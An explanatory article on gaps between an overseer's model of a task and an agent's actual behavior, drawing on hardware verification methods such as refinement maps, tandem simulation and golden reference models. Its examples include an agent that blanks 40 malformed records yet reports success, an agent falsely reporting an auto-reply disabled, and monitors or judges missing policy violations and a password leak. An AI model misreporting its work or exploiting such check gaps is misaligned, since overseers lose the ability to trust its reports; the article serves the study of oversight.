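# Abstraction gaps between an overseer's model of a task and an agent's actual behavior

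## What is an abstraction gap between an overseer and an agent?

An abstraction gap is a difference in detail, or in concepts, between a description of correct behavior and the behavior someone checks against it. The gap matters for AI agents, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, and act on their surroundings, with little or no human oversight. An overseer, meaning the person, model or program that judges an agent's behavior, rarely follows every step and instead relies on something simpler, such as a task description, a test or a log. Whatever these leave out goes unchecked. Chip designers face the same difficulty when they compare a detailed circuit with a simpler model of what it should do, and they have developed explicit ways to state what such a comparison covers.

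Suppose a company asks an agent to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. Forty of the records contain errors that the new database rejects, such as free text in a date field. The agent copies the other 9,960 records correctly, inserts a blank row for each malformed one, and reports that the job is done. The company counts 10,000 rows in both databases, so its first check passes. It then compares checksums, which are short numbers computed from a record's content that change when the content changes. This check fails on the full set because 40 pairs differ, but it passes if the company compares only the well-formed records.

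The checks gave conflicting results for the same agent behavior, and explaining why requires four terms. The *reference* describes correct behavior, here that every record in the old database should reappear in the new one with the same content. The *implementation* is the detailed thing being checked, here what the agent actually did. The *observation function*, obs, selects which parts of behavior the check compares. The *set of legal inputs*, D, contains the cases on which the reference and implementation must agree.

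| Check | What obs keeps of each record | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row count | Whether a row exists | All 10,000 records | Pass |
| Full checksum | The content | All 10,000 records | Fail, on 40 records |
| Restricted checksum | The content | The 9,960 well-formed records | Pass |

The row count passes because its observation function ignores the rows' content. It would also pass if one row were lost and another duplicated. The restricted checksum passes because D excludes the only records on which anything went wrong. Whether that exclusion is reasonable depends on what the company wanted done with malformed records, which neither database shows. If the instructions allowed the agent to drop them, the remaining 9,960 records are the right D, but if those forty customers have open complaints, the exclusion hides a real problem.

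### The equivalence statement

Ecker, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *From Physical Devices to RTL Models*, give the general form of such a comparison for hardware:

for all x in D: obs(H, x) = obs(L, m(x))

H is the higher-level, abstract model and L is the lower-level, detailed one. The map m translates an input of H into the corresponding input of L. The formula means that, for every legal input, the check observes the same thing from H as it does from L on the matching input. In the migration, x is a record, H returns that record unchanged, m(x) is the same record in the old database's storage format, and L is everything the agent does to it.

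Two models can differ in internal timing and intermediate values and still be equivalent at the points that obs selects, so the agent may copy records in any order and retry any number of times. Ecker and colleagues describe the aim as showing that the detailed model preserves the properties the abstract one guarantees, which is weaker than showing that the two are identical.

In chip design, a golden reference model usually serves as H. *TheHuzz* (2022) describes it as a model at a higher level of abstraction, typically software, whose outputs engineers compare with those of the register-transfer level (RTL) design. An RTL design describes a circuit as registers and the logic that updates them at each clock tick. *BEHAVE* (2026) requires details such as bit widths, overflow behavior and initial state to be explicit before a program can serve as a reference. Designers can also write out the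 map m, which they call a refinement map.

Tools for checking agents have the same parts under other names. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a framework for monitors that check an agent's events as it runs, separates a "projection", which selects the events a monitor may receive, from an "abstraction", which translates them into the monitor's input language. The projection corresponds to obs, and the abstraction corresponds to m but maps in the opposite direction, from the detailed side up. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, compares the final database field by field with a "golden state" and also checks for side effects such as duplicate records. The agent can take any route to that state. For 30 of the tasks, the designers had to add a written criterion about the agent's final response because the database alone could not show whether the agent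 had met every requirement.

### How a check goes wrong

A *missed divergence* is a real fault that the comparison does not show, as when the row count passes even though forty customers have lost their data. A *false alarm* is a reported mismatch where the implementation is acceptable. If the new database writes dates in a different format from the old one, a checksum over the raw text fails on every dated record, although no information is lost.

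A *shared error* is a mistake that appears in both the reference and the implementation, so the two agree even though both are wrong. Suppose the company prepares its table of expected results with the same import software the agent used, and that software silently blanks malformed rows. Both tables then contain the same forty blanks, and even the full checksum passes. A finer observation function would not reveal the error, because the tables do not differ.

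*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured how often evaluators wrongly passed or wrongly failed 2,160 simulated airline and retail service conversations in which agents could change a database. One evaluator compared the final database with a correct one. Another was a language model that judged the transcript. A third applied a rule based only on whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred. Two people labeled 120 of the conversations, and Im weighted the results to represent the full set. The language model wrongly passed 39.9% of conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%, while the database comparison wrongly passed 7.0% and wrongly failed 11.2%.

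In 11 of the labeled conversations, the agent made a change that company policy forbade, such as canceling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11. The two-fact rule caught them all with far less information because it checked the one detail that decided those cases. The judge had the whole conversation but did not use that detail. The rule still wrongly passed 21.6% of conversations, and by design it accepts any expected change, whatever its content. The strongest judge model in the study passed 6 of the 11. When it was also given the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the conversations that were correct. Because there were only 11 cases and Im was one of the two labelers, the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

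### Four sources of trouble

A mismatch is hard to interpret because it can have several causes. Ecker and colleagues list a defect in the implementation, a wrong interface map, a tool problem, an inadequate model, and use of the model outside its domain. They warn engineers never to assume that the most detailed model is the correct one. A match is no easier to interpret. For agents, it helps to separate four sources of problems because each needs a different fix.

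The observation may omit the relevant detail, as the row count does. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) reports an example in which a user asked an agent to turn off an email auto-reply. The agent picked the right account, called the right tool, got no error and reported success, quoting the updated record as evidence. But it had stored the text "False" where the system needed the logical value false, and software of this kind treats any non-empty text as true, so the auto-reply stayed on. The two values look the same on a screen, so only a check that compared data types could tell them apart.

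People miss such things too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the available tests. Participants were told explicitly that the tests covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

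*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) separates the effect of omitted detail from that of a careless overseer. Language-model verifiers saw the same recorded agent runs in full and then in coarser form, with everything else held fixed. Of the judgments that were correct on the full record, 31.0% failed when several operations appeared as one combined action, 30.9% when part of the work sat behind a sub-agent, and 20.3% when the earlier history was compacted. These failures include cases where the verifier gave no usable verdict, which is a milder fault than a wrong one. Restoring the missing detail recovered 85.5% of the failures. The controls show that asking again would have recovered some of them anyway, but exact restoration recovered more than repetition did.

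The map can also pair the wrong things. If the company compares row 1 with row 1 and row 2 with row 2, but the new database sorts its rows by surname, nearly every checksum fails and raises a false alarm. The opposite error, a false match, is worse. Suppose the company compares the new database with the export file the agent made along the way, and the agent had already blanked the forty records in that file. Everything matches because the company is comparing two versions of the agent's own work. Ecker and colleagues call this danger "proving the wrong relationship", and their remedy is to align the interfaces before comparing any behavior.

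There can be more than one reasonable way to map an agent's run to a log, even when everyone is careful. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) consider a rule that no one may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. An agent acquires a file and delegates work on it to a sub-agent. If the log records the parent's release before the sub-agent starts, the run satisfies the rule. An equally reasonable log records the release after the sub-agent finishes, and the same run then breaks the rule. Barke and Murali conclude that designers should define the step from run to log as a formal object in its own right.

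The reference itself can be wrong. If the company's instructions state that malformed records hold nothing of value and may become blank rows, the agent can comply and pass every check based on the instructions, but the forty customers' records are still lost. Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification meets users' needs. The equivalence statement covers only verification. A reference can also be incomplete. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests monitors on task documents with key conditions deleted. It gives the example of a missing rule for scoring unanswered questions, an omission that can reverse a ranking of models.

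Shared errors occur when the overseer and the agent are wrong in the same way, which is a concern when the overseer is also a language model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies as judges of paired responses. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By their formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, three judges with ρ = 0.56 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. This weakens the assumption that models from different companies make independent errors, but it is only indirect evidence about whether a judge shares the mistakes of the agent it oversees, because the experiment compared judges with each other.

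Finally, the overseer may have no concept for what happened. Suppose the company's migration dashboard sorts records into "moved" and "not moved". If a blank row replaces a record, neither category fits, but the dashboard counts the record as moved. This differs from plain omission, because an overseer who knows about placeholder rows can quickly add a test for them, but one who has never thought of them does not know what to add. Barke and Murali describe an email agent whose monitor has a vocabulary of only two events, reading mail and sending it. The agent reads a message, leaks a password and sends a reply, and the monitor reports no violation of its rule about replies. They suggest forbidding by default any action the vocabulary does not list, which can work only if the system detects the unlisted action. The problem is harder when the agent's learned concepts differ from the overseer's.

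### Why not check everything?

A reference with all the detail of the implementation would itself need checking, and that would be as hard as checking the implementation. For the migration, the reference would have to specify how to handle every record, format conversion and retry, which amounts to doing the migration a second time.

Hardware engineers face an extreme form of this limit. Ecker and colleagues note that analyzing a whole chip as a physical structure is computationally infeasible. As a rule of thumb, they estimate that one line of RTL represents 10–25 logic gates and 100–625 transistors. An RTL simulation may perform one addition where a gate-level simulation processes thousands of signal changes. They consider the best model to be the one that requires the least effort while still representing the property under investigation. Choosing that model requires knowing which property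 to investigate. A chip's specification lists many such properties, but a request to "move the records" lists almost none, so someone has to think of malformed dates before their handling can be investigated.

Closer checking also takes human overseers time. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. This does not prove that the extra time caused the success, but an overseer who doubled the time spent on every task would lose much of the time that delegation saves.

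Several areas of AI safety research start from this constraint. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes a reward model as turning people's preferences between responses into a numerical score for each response. Developers then train a system to score well, so the training target omits anything the raters could not observe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the search for methods by which weaker but trustworthy overseers, human or machine, can supervise stronger systems. Interpretability, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), studies how AI models work internally and tries to make this understandable to people. It shifts observation from the agent's outputs to its internals, which are far more detailed, so the overseer again needs a simplified account.

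## How do chip designers check a design against a more abstract reference?

Chip designers describe the same circuit at several levels of detail. They restrict what they build so that the details left out of a more abstract description do not change the result.

### Levels of hardware design

A chip is a three-dimensional arrangement of metal, insulator and treated silicon. Engineers group these structures into transistors, which work as electrically controlled switches, and group transistors into gates, which compute simple logical functions. Gates form the registers and arithmetic units that appear in a register-transfer level (RTL) description. Above RTL, an instruction set architecture lists the commands a processor accepts and how each changes the state that software can see. A system model describes what a whole component does, such as encrypting a message, without specifying how the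 circuit does it.

| Description | What it leaves out | When the omission is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors as circuit components | Geometry and the spread of fields through space | The circuit is much smaller than the wavelength of its signals |
| Gates | Exact voltages | Every output voltage falls well inside the range that the next input accepts |
| RTL | Exact timing within a clock cycle | Signals settle before the next clock tick and do not change too soon after it |
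| Instruction set or system model | Clock cycles and internal registers | The design has the right software-visible state whenever a command finishes |

Ecker and colleagues use the term "design discipline" for a constraint that engineers impose to keep a simpler description accurate. The rules about voltages and clock ticks in the table are examples.

A wire carries a continuous voltage, but a gate-level model contains only 0 and 1. To make the model accurate, designers set four voltage limits. A gate sending 0 must output at most V_OL, and the next gate must read any input up to V_IL, which is higher than V_OL, as 0. A gate sending 1 must output at least V_OH, and the next gate must read any input above V_IH, which is lower than V_OH, as 1. The differences V_IL − V_OL and V_OH − V_IH are the noise margins. If V_OL is 0.4 volts and V_IL is 0.8 volts, interference can add up to 0.4 volts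 to a 0 without changing how the next gate reads it. That gate then sends a fresh signal within the output limits, so small errors do not build up along a chain of gates.

Voltages between V_IL and V_IH have no logical value. Simulators mark them with the symbol X, which they also use for values that are unknown or in conflict. An X means the digital model cannot determine whether the wire holds 0 or 1.

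RTL relies on a similar rule about time. Its tick-by-tick description is accurate if the clock period T_clk satisfies

T_clk ≥ t_cq + t_comb + t_setup + t_uncertainty

Here t_cq is the time a register takes to put out its new value after a clock tick, and t_comb is the time the logic takes to process that value. The result must then hold steady for t_setup before the next tick, and t_uncertainty allows for variation in tick timing. If these times are 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.05 nanoseconds, they add up to 0.95, so a clock period of 1 nanosecond is long enough. If heat slows the logic to 0.8 nanoseconds, the total rises to 1.05 and the receiving register may store a wrong value. A separate hold-time rule requires that new data not arrive so early that it disturbs the value a register is still storing.

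An ordinary RTL simulation would show the correct result in both cases because it doesn't model these delays. Engineers therefore check timing separately, and the RTL results apply to the physical chip only if the design passes that check.

### The golden reference model

To check that the RTL does what its architects intended, engineers compare it with a golden reference model. The voltage and timing rules that justify the step from transistors up to RTL do not show this. Architects typically write the reference model in C++ or in SystemC, a C++ library for describing hardware, according to *FormalRTL* (2026).

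For processors, the reference is often an instruction-set simulator, a program that carries out instructions one at a time without modeling the circuit. *Verification and Validation (V&V)-in-the-Loop for RISC-V Design* (2026) describes a project that uses one called Spike to check processors built for RISC-V, an open instruction set. For the project's vector unit, one checker compares the software-visible state with Spike's. A second checks whether the signals between the vector unit and the main core follow the interface's rules.

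The scope of the comparison depends on what engineers record from the circuit. *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification* (2026) describes a probe that records each instruction as it completes on a processor that runs many threads in parallel. The record includes the instruction's address, its destination register, the threads that were active and the data each one produced. This record is the observation function in the equivalence statement.

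Many reference models don't represent clock cycles, partly because simulation is faster without them. *Comparing Methods for the Cross-Level Verification of SystemC Peripherals with Symbolic Execution* (2025) explains that a SystemC model written at RTL simulates slowly because it synchronizes its operations to clock edges. A transaction-level model represents data transfers without the individual signals, and it lets each process run ahead until it reaches a set synchronization point.

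The other reason is that a specification often doesn't fix how many cycles a circuit should take. Two correct circuits may return the same answer after three cycles and after seven, and a cycle-by-cycle comparison with either one would reject the other. *BEHAVE* avoids this by recording data only at clock ticks when a transfer takes place, meaning that the sender marks the data as valid and the receiver is ready to accept them. It then feeds the recorded inputs to the reference and compares the reference's outputs with the recorded ones, however many cycles the circuit took to produce them.

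*BEHAVE* also contrasts two Python references for a circuit that divides whole numbers. One follows the circuit cycle by cycle and tracks its control state, while the other calculates the answer in a single call. The single-call version specifies only the result, so it can also be used to check a circuit with a different internal design, but it cannot check timing. If the specification requires an answer within five cycles, engineers need either a separate timing check or a cycle-accurate reference like those the chip designer ARM supplies for its processors, according to *FormalRTL*.

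### Tandem simulation with a refinement map

The steps of an untimed reference don't line up with a circuit's clock cycles, so engineers have to specify which values in the two models correspond and when they should agree. A refinement map records both. In tandem simulation, engineers run the two models side by side and use the map to compare them during the run instead of only at the end.

Processor designers could check a design against a more abstract reference early on because instructions give natural points at which to compare the two. Accelerators, circuits built for one kind of work such as encryption or image processing, had no instruction set. In *Instruction-Level Abstraction (ILA)*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) treated the commands an accelerator receives as its instructions. Their model includes the architectural state, meaning the values that persist from one instruction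 to the next, and leaves out the circuit's internal bookkeeping. They argue that register-transfer level (RTL) code is a poor specification because it exposes cycle-level behavior that software never relies on.

*Generalizing Tandem Simulation* (Xing, Gupta and Malik, 2022) applies this to an accelerator for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common encryption method. The processor controls the accelerator by writing to particular memory addresses. The model has five instructions: set the key, set the length of the text, set its address, start encrypting and read the status. Each instruction has a decode condition, which determines when it applies, and an update function, which determines what it changes. For example, the instruction to set the key applies when the input address is hexadecimal ff10 and the command is 2, and it copies the input data into the key.

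The refinement map has two main parts, a variable map and an instruction map. The variable map pairs each of the model's six architectural variables with its counterpart in the circuit. For example, the key corresponds to the output of one register, and the model's data memory corresponds to the circuit's memory and the signals that control writes to it. The instruction map gives the conditions under which each instruction starts and finishes in the circuit. "Start encrypt" finishes when the status register returns to 0, and the other four instructions finish after one clock cycle.

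A short test would run as follows:

1. The test issues "set key". The abstract model copies the key in one step.
2. In the circuit simulation, a monitor detects that the decode condition for "set key" holds. One cycle later, it marks the instruction as finished.
3. A comparator checks the architectural variables against their partners in the circuit.
4. The test issues "start encrypt". The abstract model loads, encrypts and stores each block of text. The circuit takes many cycles to do the same, and the monitor waits for the status register to reach 0.
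5. The comparator checks the variables again, including the data in memory.

While the circuit is encrypting, the check does not compare its counters or partly encrypted data with the abstract model, because the map does not list them. One abstract model can therefore serve for different circuits. Xing and colleagues used the same AES model for two implementations that organize the encryption differently, with a separate map for each.

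The map also depends on the circuit signaling that it has finished. If a faulty circuit never returned its status to 0, step 5 would never happen, and engineers would need a time limit to catch the fault.

Engineers can compare less often by setting checkpoints every thousand instructions, at chosen instructions, or whenever some condition holds. They can also run a long warm-up on the abstract model alone and then copy its values into the circuit simulation. The abstract model has no values for the circuit's internal registers, so engineers reset those registers before loading the architectural variables. A fault that depends on what the warm-up would have left in the internal registers could therefore escape the test.

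### Seven case studies

Xing and colleagues tried the method on four accelerator implementations and three RISC-V processors. GaussianBlur processes images, and FlexNLP runs neural networks for language. The table gives sizes in lines of code. The last column shows the time spent monitoring and comparing after every instruction, divided by the time spent simulating the implementation.

| Design | Abstract model | Refinement map | Implementation | Added checking time |
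|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES (block) | 236 | 73 | 1,078 | 0.1% |
| AES (round) | 236 | 62 | 321 | 8.5% |
| GaussianBlur | 285 | 147 | 11,375 | 5.8% |
| FlexNLP | 5,807 | 459 | 18,338 | 0.6% |
| Pico | 584 | 208 | 2,014 | 8.7% |
| Piccolo | 584 | 223 | 6,063 | 5.8% |
| Rocket Core | 584 | 213 | 13,468 | 0.8% |

The map is much smaller than the implementation in every case, although line counts are only a rough guide to effort. A tool generated three of the implementations from shorter programs, which exaggerates the difference. For Rocket Core, engineers wrote 3,856 lines, which the tool expanded to 13,468. The abstract model is not always small, and FlexNLP's has almost a third as many lines as the implementation.

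Xing and colleagues emphasize that checking adds less than 1% to the running time for practical designs such as FlexNLP and Rocket Core. For four of the seven designs it adds between 5% and 9%. These figures leave out the time to run the abstract model, which is trivial for Rocket Core but nearly doubles the total for the round-based AES design, because that implementation is a C program already so abstract that the model runs hardly any faster. Skipping the warm-up saves a lot of time when the design is much more detailed than the model. With 95% of the instructions run on the abstract model alone, the block-based AES design, FlexNLP and Rocket Core all ran more than 10 times faster, against a theoretical maximum of 20.

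The tests exposed one real bug, in the round-based AES design. A loop wrongly included its upper bound, so in some tests the accelerator encrypted one block too many. The comparison failed immediately after the "start encrypt" instruction that caused the error, about a third of the way through the test. A check of only the blocks the user had asked to encrypt could have missed the bug, because the error was in the data beyond them.

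To measure how quickly the method finds errors, Xing and colleagues also planted bugs. In each design they put a wrong condition, a wrong value in a calculation and a wrong logical operator, one at a time and at random places. The real AES bug replaced one planted bug, which made 21 cases in all. They compared tandem simulation with running each test to the end and checking only the final results. In the median case, tandem simulation found the bug after 11% of the full test time, and in 19 of the 21 cases it needed less than 40%. The slowest case took 82%, because FlexNLP did not use the corrupted data until late in the test.

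Xing and colleagues made every test long enough to expose its bug, so the experiment measures how soon the method finds an error, not how many errors it would miss. The full tests lasted only 1 to 15 seconds, so the method saved little time in absolute terms. An early mismatch also helps an engineer find the cause, because the fault is usually close to the instruction where the two models diverged.

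### When does a map exist?

To prove that an implementation is correct, engineers need a map that works for every possible run, not just for the tests they use in tandem simulation. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) asked when such a map exists.

They treat a system as a set of allowed behaviors, where a behavior is a sequence of states. Each state has a part visible from outside and an internal part. An implementation is correct if the specification also allows every visible behavior that the implementation allows. A refinement mapping f proves this by assigning a state of the specification to each state of the implementation. It must meet four conditions:

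- **R1.** f leaves the visible part of the state unchanged.
- **R2.** f takes every initial state of the implementation to an initial state of the specification.
- **R3.** If the implementation can move from state s to state t, then the specification can move from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) and f(t) are the same state.
- **R4.** f takes every behavior of the implementation to one that meets the specification's supplementary property, which is typically a requirement that something eventually happens.

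The last part of R3 allows the implementation to take many small steps while the specification stays in the same state, as when a circuit spends hundreds of cycles on one instruction. The method is practical because R1 to R3 concern single states and single steps, so engineers can check them without reasoning about whole histories.

A mapping can fail to exist even when the implementation is correct. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) gives the example of a system that receives whole numbers and, after each one, outputs the average so far. Suppose the specification stores the full list of inputs, while the implementation stores only their sum and count. The two always produce the same averages.

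The implementation holds a sum of 1 and a count of 2 after the inputs 3 and −2, and also after the inputs 0 and 1. The specification holds a different list in each case, so no function of the implementation's state can recover the right list. The implementation has discarded information that the specification keeps, although no output depends on that information.

Engineers solve this by adding a *history variable* to the implementation, a list h that records each input. Nothing in the implementation reads h, so adding it doesn't change the visible behavior. The mapping can then set the specification's list equal to h. The history variable exists only in the proof, so the finished product never needs to store it.

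Sometimes the missing information concerns choices the implementation has not made yet. Abadi and Lamport describe a specification that picks ten arbitrary values in advance and then displays them one by one. The implementation picks each value just before displaying it. An observer could not tell the two apart, but at the start the specification's state already contains ten values that the implementation has not chosen. A *prophecy variable* supplies a guess about those later choices, and a run is possible only if its guesses are correct. Adding the variable does not remove any visible behavior, because every original run has a version with the right guesses.

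The specification and the implementation may also take different numbers of steps. Suppose both are clocks that display hours and minutes and keep the seconds hidden. A specification that advances one second at a time needs 60 steps to change the display, while an implementation that advances ten seconds at a time needs six. Abadi and Lamport fix this by letting prophecy variables add steps that leave the implementation's original state unchanged.

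Their completeness theorem shows that these additions are enough under certain conditions. If an implementation is correct, engineers can add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to it and obtain a refinement mapping, provided that three conditions hold:

- The implementation is *machine closed*. Its supplementary property may require something to happen eventually, but it must not rule out any finite sequence of steps that the basic rules allow.
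- The specification has *finite invisible nondeterminism*. Any finite stretch of visible behavior is compatible with only finitely many choices of the internal states.
- The specification is *internally continuous*. If it forbids a complete behavior, this must be apparent from the visible part, which may be infinite, together with some finite portion of the whole.

In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls that he suspected history and prophecy variables were enough, and that Abadi, in working out the proof, found conditions Lamport had not expected.

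A refinement mapping can be hard to find even when one exists. Lamport and Merz report that they never could define the original kind of prophecy variable for a realistic example, and they propose a simpler kind that predicts which of several actions will come next. They also describe a later theorem that does not need the three conditions if the proof language is expressive enough. Its proof works by predicting the system's entire behavior in advance. They point out that this defeats the purpose of a refinement mapping, which is to let people reason about one step at a time.

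### Simulation and formal proof

Simulation tests the equivalence statement only on the inputs engineers run, while a formal equivalence proof covers every legal input, given the map and the proof's other assumptions. Even a small component can have far more inputs than engineers could simulate. A single 128-bit block of text for the AES accelerator has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Simulation can therefore reveal errors, but a design that passes every test may still be wrong. Engineers can improve the tests by searching for neglected cases. *BEHAVE*, for example, starts with random inputs and then uses a solver to look for inputs that reach parts of the design the random ones missed.

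A proof may also be incomplete. Bounded model checking, a widely used method, examines every possible run, but only up to a fixed number of steps. Huang and colleagues used it on Rocket Core, where the instruction check ran for 86 hours and covered 40 clock cycles. With this check, they found that the instruction for returning from an interruption set a status bit to 0 when the specification required 1, and the processor's developers fixed the error. They found no other violation in the 40 cycles checked, but they caution that an instruction waiting for data from memory might take longer.

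They did finish proofs for other designs, including an accelerator that blurs images. To make that proof manageable, they replaced the blurring calculation with an unspecified function, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The proof therefore establishes that the circuit moves the right pixels to the right places, and engineers have to verify the arithmetic separately. Checking the circuit took 2 hours 50 minutes against a high-level model and more than 16 hours against a model that included the buffering.

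The amount of internal detail in the map also affects how long verification takes. Engineers often prefer to compare only external outputs, since this requires no knowledge of how the circuit works inside. Deutschmann, Ayoub and colleagues, in *Formal RTL Sign-off with Abstract Models*, tested this approach on a circuit that parses a sequence of bytes, and proving its outputs correct took about three hours. With a map of the circuit's internal states, the proof took four and a half minutes, but they estimate that an engineer would need two to three days to write such a map by hand.

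They then automated most of that work. An engineer selects the bits that control the circuit's behavior, which were 18 of more than 1,600 in this design. Their tool then drives the circuit into each abstract state and checks whether each selected bit is always 0 or always 1 in that state. It took about 40 minutes to produce a usable map.

SHA-512 is a standard function that turns data into a short fingerprint. For a circuit that computes it, the proof that the final output was correct had not finished after several days. Deutschmann and colleagues suggest dividing the calculation into shorter stages and adding an abstract state to the reference for each stage. This would make the proof easier but the reference more detailed.

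## Which errors does a hardware reference model hide or invent?

Engineers write golden reference models by hand, leave things out of them, and sometimes adjust them to suit the design under test. Any of these practices can hide a real fault or produce a mismatch even when the circuit is acceptable.

### Bugs that the comparison misses

One way to find out what a reference model hides is to check the circuit without it. Jia, You and colleagues (2026), in *VSPECTOR*, did this for two open-source RISC-V processors, CVA6 and XiangShan. Their tool, VSpector, uses a language model to check RTL code directly against the official written specification. It works in four stages:

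1. It splits the specification into single rules, such as a rule that an instruction must ignore certain bits of its input.
2. For each rule, it searches for the code that implements it.
3. It judges whether the code breaks the rule, and fetches more code if it can't decide.
4. It rechecks each suspected violation, first against the whole specification, which may contain an exception, and then against the whole code base.

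VSpector made 5,685 such checks and reported 217 violations. The researchers inspected every violation and confirmed 148, which came from 73 distinct bugs. Forty-two of the bugs were previously unreported, and the processors' developers have since fixed or confirmed 30 of those.

XiangShan's developers test their processor against NEMU, a simulator they also maintain. Jia and colleagues looked up each of the 25 XiangShan bugs in NEMU's source code.

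| XiangShan bugs | What NEMU does | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Makes the same mistake | The two agree, so no test reveals the bug |
| 7 | Leaves the behavior out | There is nothing to compare |
| 9 | Follows the specification | A test reveals the bug if it triggers it |

A comparison with NEMU could therefore not have revealed 16 of the 25 bugs, however many tests the engineers ran.

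One of the seven omissions resulted from an effort to avoid false alarms. XiangShan has counters for events inside the processor. When a counter overflows, the specification requires the processor to set a bit that requests an interrupt. If software writes to the register containing that bit in the same clock cycle, XiangShan drops the request. NEMU's counters always read zero, which the specification allows, so they never overflow. A direct comparison would have raised a false alarm at every correct overflow. To prevent this, the testing framework copies the bit from the circuit into NEMU. The two bits then always match, even when the circuit's bit is wrong.

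Engineers could have caught the nine bugs that NEMU does not share or omit only by running tests that triggered them. For example, XiangShan has an instruction that deletes the stored address translations of one virtual machine, which software identifies by a 14-bit number. The specification requires the processor to ignore the bits above those 14, but XiangShan compared 16. If either extra bit was 1, the number matched no stored translation, so the outdated translations stayed in place. A test program exposes this bug only if it turns on two-stage address translation, stores a translation, changes the page-table entry it came from, runs the instruction with one of the extra bits set, and then uses the old address again.

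Automatically generated tests rarely contain such a sequence. Jia and colleagues ran DiveFuzz for 24 hours on each processor. This fuzzer generates programs and compares the processor's behavior with a reference model's. It ran 362,368 programs and found 2 of the 73 bugs that VSpector had found, neither of which was new. This comparison favors VSpector because it counts only bugs that VSpector found. DiveFuzz found six bugs in total, four of which VSpector had not reported.

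A more directed search can find some of these bugs. *BEHAVE* describes a circuit, written by a language model, that gave the right output for 8,200 random and edge-case inputs. A search guided by the circuit's structure then found an input sequence on which it failed. The circuit read a waiting-time setting after its calculation instead of saving the setting at the start.

VSpector was wrong in 69 of its 217 reports. In 30 of these, the language model misread the code or described something that could not happen or that software could not observe. In 24, it read the specification too strictly. The other 15 described faults that do not occur in practice, mostly because they require settings that the processor does not support. The tool also found only 34 of the 73 bugs when the researchers gave it whole sections of the specification instead of one rule at a time.

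VSpector works from the written specification, which avoids the reference model's mistakes but introduces the language model's. The same language model identifies suspected violations and reviews them, so it can misinterpret a rule the same way in both steps. The researchers could not measure what share of violations VSpector finds, because nobody knows how many the two processors contain.

### Mismatches that don't matter

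False alarms were a bigger problem in *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification*, which tested Vortex, an open-source graphics processor that runs each instruction on several threads at once. The tests compared every completed instruction with the result from SimX, a simulator maintained by the Vortex project. Vortex and SimX differ in many harmless ways, and it took five alignment rules to stop these differences from raising alarms.

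| Harmless difference | Alignment rule |
|---|---|
| Vortex may finish a warp's instructions out of order, while SimX never does | Sort Vortex's instructions by the order in which the warp issued them |
| Vortex gives each instruction an identifying number, while SimX leaves the number at zero | Match instructions by their position in the program, within each core and warp |
| Vortex may record one load from memory in several pieces, as data for different threads arrive | Merge the pieces before comparing |
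| Memory that the program has not yet filled may hold different values in each model | Compare loaded values only where both models should hold the same data |
| Vortex's performance counters reflect real timing, which SimX does not model | Ignore the counter's value, but still check the instruction's address and destination |

The first three rules correct the pairing of records, and the last two reduce what the check compares. Comparing every loaded value produced 429 false mismatches on one program that the engineers knew to be correct. With the fourth rule, their standard test program produced no false mismatches, but the check compared only 74 loaded values and skipped 113, so it could miss faults in those it skipped. A separate checker compares memory at the end of each run and may still catch such a fault if it affects what the program stores.

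The largest batch of spurious mismatches came from an attempt to correct SimX. RISC-V requires a certain jump instruction to clear the lowest bit of its target address. Vortex does not do this, so a program can end up at an odd address. Vortex rounds the address down when it fetches the next instruction, but SimX crashed when fetching from the odd address. The engineers first made SimX clear the bit, as the specification requires. This produced 21,968 mismatches, because SimX now held even addresses where Vortex held odd ones. They undid the change and made SimX keep the odd address and round it down only when fetching, as Vortex does.

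The engineers call these mismatches "phantom", but they came from a real violation of the specification in Vortex's jump instruction, which showed up thousands of times. They made SimX, the reference model, copy the violation, which let them look for other faults but meant the comparison could no longer reveal this one. They recorded the bug separately and changed their random tests to avoid triggering it. Anyone who fixes the instruction in Vortex will have to change SimX at the same time.

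### Runs without a verdict, and checkers that cannot fail

Sometimes a reference model can't produce an answer. SimX stops with an error when it reaches an instruction it doesn't recognize. The engineers classify such a run as "unverifiable", look for the cause, and never count it as a pass. They also keep any partial evidence, such as the 17,664 instructions that matched in one run before SimX stopped.

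When a program's cores share memory without coordinating, the result depends on which core reaches the memory first, so Vortex and SimX can disagree when both are right. The engineers therefore record the values that Vortex loaded and rerun SimX with them. In one program, 138 instructions differed on the first run, but all 5,432 matched on the second. This method assumes that the loaded values differed because of a legitimate race between cores, not a fault in loading. The engineers confirmed this for that program by tracing the first difference. In a test with interrupts, the method reduced the mismatches from 116 to 7. The 7 remained because Vortex and SimX respond to an interrupt at different instructions.

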